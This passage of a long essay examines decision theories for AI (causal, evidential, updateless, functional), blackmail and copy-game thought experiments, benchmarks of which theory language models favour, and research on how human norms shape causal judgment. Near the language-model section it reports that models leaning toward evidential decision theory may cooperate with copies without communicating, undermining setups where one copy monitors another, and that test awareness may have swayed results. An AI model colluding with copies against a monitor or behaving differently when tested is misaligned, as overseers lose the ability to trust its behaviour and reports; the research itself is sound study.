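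Suppose it misses this chance. At time 3, the two programs are causally separate, and each treats the other's decision about rewriting as settled. If the other becomes a cooperator with probability p, then becoming one too is worth 2p and staying a defector is worth 2p + 1. So neither rewrites itself, although each would have been willing to at time 1.

The agent is no less intelligent at time 3 and wants the same thing, but different events now lie downstream of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals. A CDT agent's target shifts over time because the agent always constructs counterfactuals from the present moment.

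A CDT agent at time t would want to stop this drift. By its own calculation, it would do best to rewrite itself so that from then on it does whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t. The rewritten agent would cooperate with any copy of itself made after t, but it would still do badly in any problem of this kind that began before t.

### The retro blackmail case

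Such problems matter because anybody who holds an old copy of the agent's code can create one. Soares and Fallenstein first describe an ordinary case of blackmail. A researcher has a virus that would cost the researcher and a trading AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the AI is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent had known in advance that somebody was about to steal its code, it would have rewritten itself to refuse, and the researcher would not have released the virus.

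In the retro version, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI knows this, and has one chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. The researcher studies the old code to work out whether an AI that started from it would take that chance. The AI's losses, in millions of dollars, depend on what it does and on what the researcher concludes:

| | Researcher concludes that the AI will commit to refusing | Researcher concludes that it will not |
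|---|---|---|
| AI commits to refusing | 0 | 150 |
| AI does not commit | 0 | 100 |

The researcher's conclusion depends on the old code, so nothing the AI does now can cause a different conclusion. The CDT agent therefore gives the first conclusion some probability q and compares an expected loss of 150(1 − q) for committing with 100(1 − q) for not committing. Committing never lowers the expected loss, and raises it unless q = 1. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain the researcher will expect it not to commit would even pay $49 million to avoid being patched.

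But the AI and the program in the researcher's analysis are the same program facing the same choice, so only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. The AI loses nothing if it commits and $100 million if it doesn't.

Considering the patch earlier would not help the agent. The original code exists as soon as the agent does, so even on its first day a CDT agent considering the patch regards the researcher's future conclusion as beyond its control. Only the designers could have prevented the loss, before they switched the agent on.

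Soares and Fallenstein's conclusion allows for an AI to improve its own reasoning. An agent has an incentive to get better at achieving its present target, which includes its counterfactuals as well as its preferences. By default, it has no incentive to replace those counterfactuals, because it would use them to evaluate any replacement. More intelligence would make the CDT agent more accurate about the numbers in the table without changing how it compares the rows.

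The same reasoning applies to cases that don't involve copies. The AI that paid the teacher's bonus compared each pupil with the pupils who stayed away. By that comparison, adopting the parents' reading would look like introducing an error.

The argument assumes an idealised agent that makes every decision, including decisions about its own code, by the same calculation. Real systems are less consistent. A person who defects by habit can read a paper on decision theory and change their mind without first calculating that doing so would benefit them. An AI might do the same, and its developers can also change how it decides through further training, whatever its own incentives.

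### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

One repair to CDT is to have the agent choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and then follow it. In the ordinary blackmail, refusing as a policy leads to no virus, while paying leads to a loss of $100 million, so the agent refuses even after seeing the virus. But if it still evaluates policies causally, it gives in to the retro blackmailer, because its policy cannot causally affect a prediction made from its old code.

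Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, adds a second fix. The agent considers what would happen if its *algorithm*, rather than its own hardware, gave a different output. Every copy of the algorithm would then give that output, including the one in the researcher's analysis.

| Case | CDT | CDT, choosing a policy | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game against an exact copy | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
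| Ordinary blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Retro blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

This second repair requires logical counterfactuals, the impossible suppositions about fixed calculations that Christiano's 2012 definition also relies on. People seem able to reason this way. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example about P and NP, two classes of computing problem. The claim that internet encryption would fail if P and NP were the same seems sensible, and it would still seem sensible after somebody proved that they are different.

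Nobody has turned this ability into an accepted theory. One approach is to draw a diagram like Pearl's, with a node for the algorithm and arrows to everything that runs it. An agent would then have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even if it was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to decide how to treat algorithms that merely resemble its own. If an opponent is programmed to do as the agent does 80% of the time, the diagram needs an arrow of the right strength. It is unclear what the diagram should show for an opponent that never refers to the agent but happens to think in a similar way.

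*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses diagrams of a related kind to show how the rival decision theories differ, but someone still has to decide which arrows to draw.

The other approach replaces the diagram with formal proof. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that "if my algorithm outputs this action, then this outcome follows". It takes the action in the first such proof it finds. In the game against a copy, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

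In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false assumption, and this can mislead a method that evaluates actions by proof. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trivial program that always outputs "Low". The actions High, Medium and Low would earn 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the proof method has to identify the best action for this program, and tries Medium first. It can prove that the program never outputs Medium, so it can also prove that "if the program outputs Medium, it earns 3", and it recommends Medium. The method avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice, because if it could prove that it would not take some action, it would take that action, which would be a contradiction.

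Even where the proofs work, the results can be odd, with the better predictor doing worse. In one game, a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the total is 10 or less. The person can't predict the agent but knows that it can predict them, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

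The unsolved problem is again what to hold fixed. An agent that supposes its algorithm had given a different answer to one problem must decide whether the algorithm would still give its usual answers to all the others. Lewis's account doesn't help, since it makes every claim about what would follow from an impossible supposition trivially true. People have shared habits for filling similar gaps in ordinary suppositions, but it is much less clear that they have any for this one.

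### The case for leaving causal decision theory alone

Many decision theorists would reject the argument from the start, because they think defecting against a copy is correct. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory* against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT.

Suppose a blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face such a demand again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane because you are already facing the blackmailer: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He accepts that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other would grant.

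He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents facing the same blackmail demand, the one who pays does better. FDT agents do better over a lifetime if blackmailers can recognise them and leave them alone, but that depends on who else is around, since somebody might set out to punish people who follow FDT. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. Because he values existing, under FDT he should have children and be miserable.

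How to design an agent is a separate question from which choices are rational. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who builds an agent to do well over its lifetime should care about which situations its character will get it into. An engineer could think paying is the rational response to a virus and still not want to build an AI that pays.

Schwarz would solve that problem by changing what the agent cares about. If each player in the copy game values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating yields a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects, so a CDT agent with those values cooperates. Likewise, a trading AI that would give up more than $50 million for the satisfaction of defying a blackmailer will refuse to pay. If the designers put this preference in the original code, even the retro blackmailer will find it there and be deterred.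 This is simpler than a theory of impossible suppositions, but the designers must anticipate each kind of case, and an AI that values defiance may defy people it shouldn't.

As Schwarz acknowledges, such preferences would not help in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents the problem as a conflict between two arguments that both seem valid. One is that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. The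 other is that the million is already in the second box or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

Schwarz thinks ordinary speech favours causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose the second box in Newcomb's problem is in fact empty. By the normal rules of English, he says, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. People hold the contents fixed, as they hold the past fixed by default. He allows that, with a very reliable predictor, a back-tracking reading can become available on which you would get the million. So people's ordinary habits for judging counterfactuals can lead to either answer, and the conversational context usually determines which.

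Part of the dispute may therefore concern what "would" means rather than how to choose. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some of the supposed problems for causal decision theory (CDT) are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition.

### Letting a person's judgment settle it

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* proposes that designers need not pick a side. Its first definition, U(w), scores a possible world by how good a person would judge it after idealised reflection, and the AI maximises the expected score given do(a). Somebody still has to say what "given do(a)" means, and CDT, EDT and UDT each give a different answer. The second definition scores actions directly:

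U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI now chooses the action with the highest expected U′(a). The formula no longer contains the "do", because the reflecting person works out what each action would lead to. When the retro blackmailer's demand arrives, the AI's choice depends on whether that person would judge it better to pay or to refuse. If reflection would lead the person to agree with Soares and Fallenstein, the AI refuses, and a researcher who reads its code will predict this. If it would lead them to agree with Schwarz, the AI pays.

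Christiano admits that this "feels like a bit of a cheat". He answers that a successful AI will have to reason well about the effects of its actions in any case, and no definition can remove that work. The definition can, however, avoid committing everybody in advance to one account of what those effects are.

But "how good I would judge" is itself a counterfactual, and the AI must evaluate it before it can act. Soares and Fallenstein raise this difficulty for any plan that has an AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted, because people must first trust the AI to make *that* decision. If the AI's reading of "would" is faulty, it will misjudge U′, and it will use the same faulty reading when it consults U′ about the fault.

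The best reply is that the two definitions require the AI to suppose different things. To use U, the AI has to suppose that it acts in a way it will not, and this is the step that copies and predictors make difficult. U′ only requires it to estimate a fixed list of scores, one for each action. It does not condition on an action or intervene on one, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent that expected the same judgments from the person would make the same choice. The AI still has to interpret one counterfactual about a human being correctly, but doing so gives it guidance on all the strange ones.

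That makes the scheme less circular than it looks, but not safe. The scheme depends on a prediction about idealised reflection, so it has the same difficulties as indirect normativity in defining such reflection. If the AI gets that prediction wrong, nothing in the scheme will correct it. The reply also assumes that the people reflecting don't base their judgment on predictions of what the AI will do. Wei Dai thought an AI might influence them through such predictions.

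Christiano says the person judging an action only needs to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate will not affect its estimate of the person's judgment. He thinks U′ may be the easier of the two to define, because people might have to become very unlike themselves to judge a whole possible world, while actions are "close to home".

Christiano takes another problem more seriously. A capable AI probably won't list every action and look up its score. It will also have to choose what to think about and for how long. Maximising U(w) might turn out to be a useful principle for organising all the parts of such a system, and it isn't clear that U′ could replace it. For example, an AI might score its payments by U′ but still use a causal calculation to decide which threats to consider. Christiano calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, but thinks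 the case is weaker than people often assume. Other papers study how to build particular decision theories into an AI, including *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019).

### What language models answer

Nobody chose a decision theory for today's language models, but researchers can test which one their answers favor. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test capability and have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case. Others test attitude, meaning what the model itself recommends where the theories disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes an attitude question about two exact copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second cannot see what the first has chosen. In the 2024 study, more capable models' answers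 tended to favor evidential decision theory more.

The set has grown into a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 attitude questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. So a leading model's preference for one theory no longer looks like a failure to understand the others.

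Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, again finds that more capable models agree more with EDT. Agreement also rises when a model spends more computation on its answer. However, a closer reading of the transcripts suggests that the models favour FDT, which usually gives the same answers as EDT. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it judged that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it judged that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

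One of those 12 was the letter about the scandal, with the same $150 million and $100 million. Mythos 5 declined to pay, but it also attributed the problem to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT and noted the expected answer. This weakens the result as evidence of how the model decides, because a model trained on the literature can predict the answer favoured there. Anthropic also says that awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

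Behaviour in games is better evidence. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. When the other player's choices matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. They seem to cooperate because the choices match, rather than because the other player is a copy, although the models differed considerably.

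*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas people are much more divided.

| Who answered | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% |
| Specialists in decision theory, 2020 | 21% | 73% |
| Wider public, across many surveys | About half, with a slight lead | About half |
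| Seven language models, early 2026 | All seven | None |

Most of the experts would take both boxes, but about half the public would take one, so there is no single human way of evaluating this choice for an AI to share. The figures for philosophers come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Many of the respondents chose neither option, and only 48 of all those who answered were specialists.

The same informal test had two variations. In the first, the million became $1,001, and DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to taking both boxes. EDT recommends that switch if the predictor is right 99% of the time, because taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. EDT favors one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. The switch therefore need not be a sign, as the post suggests, that the models had not been reasoning from principle.

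The second variation supposed that a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking does not cause cancer. Under the simplest version of EDT, one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, one should smoke if one enjoys it, and every model that answered gave this answer. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT best, although some philosophers think a more careful version of EDT also allows smoking.

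None of this shows that the models reached their views by reflecting on their own mistakes. They may have learned them from people who write about decision theory online. Training can also push a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used reinforcement learning to train Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the other player lost 1.

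For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each one by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 8 cooperate and 8 defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, so training strengthens defection, even though a group of cooperators would get 1 point each and a group of defectors would get nothing. The scoring holds the other 15 answers fixed, just as CDT holds the copy's choice fixed.

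After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked in the abstract. On the attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The experimenters made the effect as easy to produce as they could, and they think it very unlikely that any developer would train a commercial model on games so close to this one. A reader who favours FDT commented that even FDT should probably defect in that set-up.

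The new opinion was also rather shallow. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained model said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. But it said no all 20 times when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

Safety researchers also have reason to be unsure which decision theory they want an AI to hold. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with one another without communicating. That could help in dealings with other agents, but it would be a drawback in a system where one copy monitors another.

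## Why people imagine some alternatives and not others

A decision theory determines what an agent holds fixed when it supposes that it has acted in some way. People's counterfactual heuristics also affect which suppositions come to mind in the first place. The woman who missed her train thought about leaving home ten minutes earlier, but not about the driver falling ill or the track flooding, although either might have kept the train in the station.

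*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) uses a short story to study how rules affect people's judgments of cause. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. Both groups take them, although the receptionist keeps emailing the professors to remind them of the rule. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

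Each participant rated one statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Yet both people took a pen from the desk, and the receptionist would have had one if either of them had not, so a causal model like Pearl's treats the two acts alike.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain the difference by what people imagine. To find the cause of a problem, people imagine that some event hadn't happened and check whether the problem would still have occurred. They readily imagine something normal in place of an abnormal event, but seldom something abnormal in place of a normal one. So they think of the professor obeying the rule, and may never think of the assistant not taking her pen. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens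 and what ought to happen, which Hitchcock and Knobe suggest people combine into one rough impression.

The pen story concerns which counterfactuals people bother to state, whereas Lewis and Pearl were mainly concerned with how to judge a counterfactual once it has been stated. People seem to follow the same habit when they fill in an antecedent that mentions only what did not happen. "If the professor had not taken the pen" leaves open what he did instead, and people assume that he walked past the desk, not that he took the stapler or collapsed on the stairs. A safety scheme that refers to what would have happened "if nobody had read the answer" relies on a similar assumption. Its designers picture an ordinary day on which the answer got lost, not a disaster that killed all the readers.

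### What people mentally undo

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light. In one version, Jones left work early to run errands and took his usual route. In the other, he left at the usual time but took a scenic road. Participants then completed the sentence "if only..." as his family might have. Most wished he had left at his regular time in the first version and taken his normal route in the second.

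*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that people did not simply undo whichever event had been least likely beforehand. The focus of the story also mattered, and people could be led to undo the teenager's actions more often than Jones's. In a study of card players that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, participants preferred to imagine the losing hand being stronger rather than the winning hand being weaker, so people also tend to imagine changes for the better.

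Actions usually come to mind more easily than omissions, since at any moment there are countless things that nobody is doing. But a rule can make one omission stand out. In another of Knobe's experiments, a factory machine breaks down because nobody oiled it. Lauren was supposed to oil it and Jane was not, although oil from either of them would have kept it running. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave 3.34 to the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same statement about Jane.

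People also tend to imagine recent events, and events somebody could have controlled, going differently. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 papers on causal judgment and identified six factors that influence people's answers, including timing and whether a person acted or failed to act.

### Is it only blame?

Participants in the pen experiment may have agreed with whichever statement let them blame the professor. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this on 3,422 people with stories in which nobody deserves blame for the outcome. In one, a doctor and a pharmacist must both approve a drug. The hospital forbids its use for kidney problems because it can have dangerous side effects, but the doctor approves it anyway, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 out of 7 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5.

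Another story had no people in it, so there was nobody to blame. A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both wires touched it, participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern, which makes a simple confusion between cause and blame less likely.

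Others think the result concerns the word "cause" more than the imagination. According to *Two types of typicality*, people who say that somebody caused an outcome usually mean something closer to "is responsible for it". If so, the ratings of the professor would reveal little about which alternatives the participants imagined. Gerstenberg's work gives some reason to think that imagined alternatives matter too. It describes two clips in which ball A hits ball B in exactly the same way and B misses a gate. In one clip, B could not have reached the gate anyway. Participants said that A had prevented B from going through in the other clip but not in this one, so they must have considered what would have happened without A.

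The evidence that norms affect causal judgments is fairly strong. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) write in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* that researchers mostly debate why norms influence a wide range of judgments, not whether they do. But not every result has been replicated. Alicke, Rose and Bloom (2011) favoured an explanation based on blame in *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, and a 2018 attempt to replicate their result failed. The attempt was part of a project that reran 40 studies in experimental philosophy and replicated about 70% of them.

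The experiments are less informative about differences between cultures, because many of them recruited participants from one country. But people in the same country can also disagree about norms. In a study of acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus, opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different judgments about what had caused the death. Two societies could therefore share the habit of undoing whatever violates a norm, yet undo different events because their norms differ. An AI that had learned this habit would also have to know whose norms to apply.

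### Sampling a few imagined worlds

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned the idea into a calculation. They suppose that people imagine a handful of worlds at random and that normal events turn up in more of them. Let p be the share of imagined worlds in which some event happens. In worlds without the event, the person asks whether it was necessary: would the outcome have failed to occur, with the other events as they actually were? In worlds with the event, the person asks whether it is sufficient: would it still bring about the outcome if the background had been a little different? The event's strength as a cause is then

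strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency.

In the pen story, suppose p is 0.2 for the professor taking a pen, because that breaks the rule, and 0.9 for the assistant taking one. Both acts were necessary for the problem, so each has a necessity of 1. The professor's act is sufficient only if the assistant also takes a pen, which happens in 90% of the imagined worlds. The assistant's act is sufficient only in the 20% where the professor takes one.

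- Professor: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98
- Assistant: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

If the receptionist had needed every pen on the desk, either act alone would have caused the problem. Both acts would then have been fully sufficient, and neither would have been necessary. In this case the formula gives a strength of 0.2 to the act that broke the rule and 0.9 to the other. It therefore also makes the surprising prediction that the person who broke the rule is less of a cause than the other person.

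Icard and colleagues tested this on 426 people with stories about two characters, Billy and Suzy. In one story, both walk into a room with a motion detector, and in some versions Billy is not supposed to be there. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome.

| What the outcome required | Billy broke a rule | Billy broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both people's acts | 5.61 | 3.37 |
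| Either person's act | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment used unlikely events instead of forbidden acts and produced the same reversal. When the outcome required both events, participants rated an event as a cause at 5.58 if it was unlikely and 4.58 if it was likely. When either event was enough, the ratings were 3.89 and 4.67. Blame does not easily explain why a wrongdoer would ever seem less of a cause. However, Icard and colleagues tested only whether people's judgments fit a formula based on the idea that they sample imagined worlds, and did not test the sampling directly.

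Later versions keep the imagined worlds closer to the real one. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe models in which a person keeps each event's actual value with some probability s and otherwise draws a new value, with more normal values being more likely. If s is 0.5, the professor takes a pen in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the imagined worlds. This resembles Lewis's preference for close worlds, except that Lewis gave little or no weight to keeping particular facts the same.

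Konuk and colleagues also found that people treat combinations of events as single causes. Someone with a stomachache may blame the whole dessert plate, and that judgment isn't simply a blend of separate judgments about the cake and the pie. So the alternatives a person considers depend both on the variables in a causal model and on how the person groups them.

### Would more computation change the habit?

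People can imagine only a few alternatives, so it makes sense for them to focus on promising ones. This suggests that a system with far more computing power would not need to be so selective.

According to the formula, imagining more worlds reduces the noise in the scores but does not close the gap between the professor and the assistant. If a person imagines only five worlds, the assistant's score of 0.28 will typically be off by about 0.2. With 500 worlds, it will be off by about 0.02. The scores still settle at 0.98 for the professor and 0.28 for the assistant, because imagining more worlds does not change the weights that people give to different worlds.

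A very fast reasoner could stop using the weights and work out every way a pen might have stayed on the desk. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that a causal model alone can answer any counterfactual question about the case. They think singling out one event as "the" cause serves a different purpose, which is to direct attention to something worth changing. They give several reasons why undoing the abnormal event tends to be good advice.

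An author whose paper was rejected by a reviewer who hated the word "and" could have avoided rejection by sending it to someone else or by removing every "and". Only sending it to someone else is likely to help with the next paper. Stopping the professor from taking pens corrects a wrong, whereas stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong. In the factory, telling Jane to oil the machine whenever Lauren forgets might take Jane away from her own work, and she would have to check each time whether Lauren had done it.

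Greater computing power would make some of this advice unnecessary. A system that could predict exactly what would happen if Jane oiled the machine would not need a rule of thumb about leaving normal arrangements alone. But it would still need a standard for judging which result was better. It would also have to leave most possibilities unexamined, because there are more than any planner, however fast, can examine. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine, for example, a student who has failed a test and could truthfully say that she would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher.

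Like people, an advanced AI would probably favour alternatives that are likely or valuable, but it might value different things. Suppose an AI runs the department's supplies, and its only goal is to keep a pen on the desk as cheaply as possible. If the assistants use more pens than the professors, the first alternative it considers may be one in which the assistants get none. Most people would think that unfair, even though the AI selects alternatives in much the same way as they do.

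*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* casts some doubt on whether the human habit is well designed for choosing what to change. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, people rated agents who broke a norm as more causal, even when the norm was silly or had nothing to do with the outcome. Enforcing such a norm would not prevent the outcome from happening again. People may be following a rule that takes little effort and works most of the time, or they may just be biased. Either way, a system that was only trying to find effective changes would have no reason to copy the habit.

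### Reasons to expect convergence

Any system that acts in the world has to learn what its actions would bring about. Hitchcock and Knobe use the example of a correlation between being beaten as a child and being violent as an adult. The correlation is enough to predict which children are more likely to become violent, but somebody who wants to prevent violence needs to know whether the beatings cause it. Causal structure of this kind is available to any learner, and an AI that got it badly wrong would be bad at achieving anything. This is a good reason to expect an AI and a person to agree about what would follow if the professor left his pen, but a much weaker reason to expect both to think of the professor first.

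If people imagine some alternatives and not others because doing so serves a purpose, then systems that share the purpose should tend to share the habit. This is a further reason to expect an AI to imagine the same alternatives as people. An AI that works in a human office or factory has to fit in with people who rely on the workplace's rules. It would do well to think first of Lauren doing her job, because everybody else has planned on that. Human norms are useful information to such a system even if it does not care about them. But this reason weakens as the system becomes able to rearrange the factory or do without the people in it.

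Assigning blame is a more specifically human purpose. A system that never needs to hold anyone responsible could ignore blame in its own planning, but would still need to consider it when explaining events to people. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues (2025), in *When AI meets counterfactuals*, discuss systems that would reconstruct a road accident from video and simulate whether it would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. With enough computing power, such a system could simulate the crash at any speed, but this would not settle whether the right comparison was the speed limit or the speed of the surrounding traffic. That depends on what the court is trying to decide. Kirfel and colleagues therefore propose an ethical framework to guide and constrain the simulations.

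Training on human text might also pass on the habit, since people constantly write about regrets, excuses and who was at fault. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) expects models to pick up biases that language reflects, but not those that people learn only through experience. When the experimenters gave models lists of cases in which a supposed cause made no difference to a health outcome, the answers varied widely between models, so training on similar text had evidently not given them all the same way of judging causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people on causal problems, also leaves open whether models inherit human biases.

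Even if a model learns human habits from text, later training may change them. An agent that has lost these habits has little incentive by default to restore them, for the same reason that a causal decision theorist keeps its way of evaluating choices.

### Options that people never considered

Human heuristics rely on a sense of what is normal, which people lack for things they have never thought of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would have many options people have never thought of, and that human concepts would fit them badly. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have thought of, so he imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants.

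In one of his stories, these humans get great satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. It doesn't help to ask what the ants would have said about the farms if consulted, because they have no habits for filling in that supposition.

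In a later story, the humans try harder, and a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" studies what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this and cannot settle it by asking an ant. Conitzer doubts that the question is even meaningful, because an ant that could understand it would have to be a very different creature.

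This is a harder case than the ones Yudkowsky considered. Fred, the hunter-gatherer, could in principle go to school, and somebody could check a modest extrapolation of his wishes by explaining it to him. The Council can't check its extrapolation with the ants in this way. Conitzer points out that if the Council falls back on giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, that decision comes more from its own view of what is good for ants than from anything the ants want.

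People may not be as limited as ants. They have language and can learn for generations, with help from AI, so perhaps nothing important will stay beyond them forever. A superintelligent system could then explain an unfamiliar option, and people could extend their habits to it as they have to aeroplanes and bank loans. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence can't go much further than ours, but he sees no reason to be confident about it. He mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its development.

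His argument applies most strongly to schemes such as coherent extrapolated volition, which depend on what people would want after vast changes. It applies less to the counterfactual oracle, because everybody understands what it means for a sales forecast to go unread.

### How hard the system optimises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it matters less whether an AI generalises as humans do if the AI is not optimising hard. Suppose, for example, that an AI rates a million possible plans by how much it thinks people would approve of them after reflection, and it misjudges this for 1% of the plans. If it picks at random from the plans it rates as acceptable, and its mistakes are no more common among those than elsewhere, it will pick a misjudged plan about one time in a hundred. If it instead searches all the plans for the one with the highest rating, its search includes 10,000 misjudged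 plans. Some of them may have absurdly high ratings because the AI misjudged them, and it is likely to choose one of those.

A system that settles for familiar, good-enough plans can therefore tolerate a fairly rough match with human heuristics. It will also mostly face cases where people have clear intuitions, because ordinary plans have familiar consequences. Most proposals for indirect normativity lack this protection because they direct the AI to maximize some quantity.

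In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans are allowed to act on what they have learned, but only in ways that the ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its nest. When a fungus spreads, the humans identify it but are not allowed to develop a treatment, because that is far beyond the ants' understanding, and many colonies die. An AI limited to plans that people already understand would avoid most of the strange counterfactuals, but it would also have to pass over some cures. Restraint alone would not make a mistaken reading harmless either, because the supplies AI could keep pens from the assistants without searching very hard.

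### Language models and the norm effect

If people's first thoughts are partly about what is likely and partly about what is good, the same might be true of language models, but a result from July 2026 makes this harder to test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions may be able to describe how often each answer should occur, yet fail to produce answers with those frequencies when asked for one at a time. The paper traces the failure to that training. A model's "first thought" may therefore reflect this fault more than any preference for good outcomes.

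That is a problem for an earlier experiment on GPT-4. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked the model separately for the average and ideal amounts of something, such as hours of television a day, and then for the first number that came to mind. For television, the average was 3.36 hours, the ideal 1.85 and the first number 3.25. Across 36 topics, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average 24 times, which would rarely happen by chance.

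But GPT-4 gave a first number between 2 and 4 for 25 of the 36 topics, whatever the question was. It answered 3.7 for the number of calories a person eats in a day. Because the ideal amount of most of these things is low, a program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side 26 times, more often than GPT-4 did.

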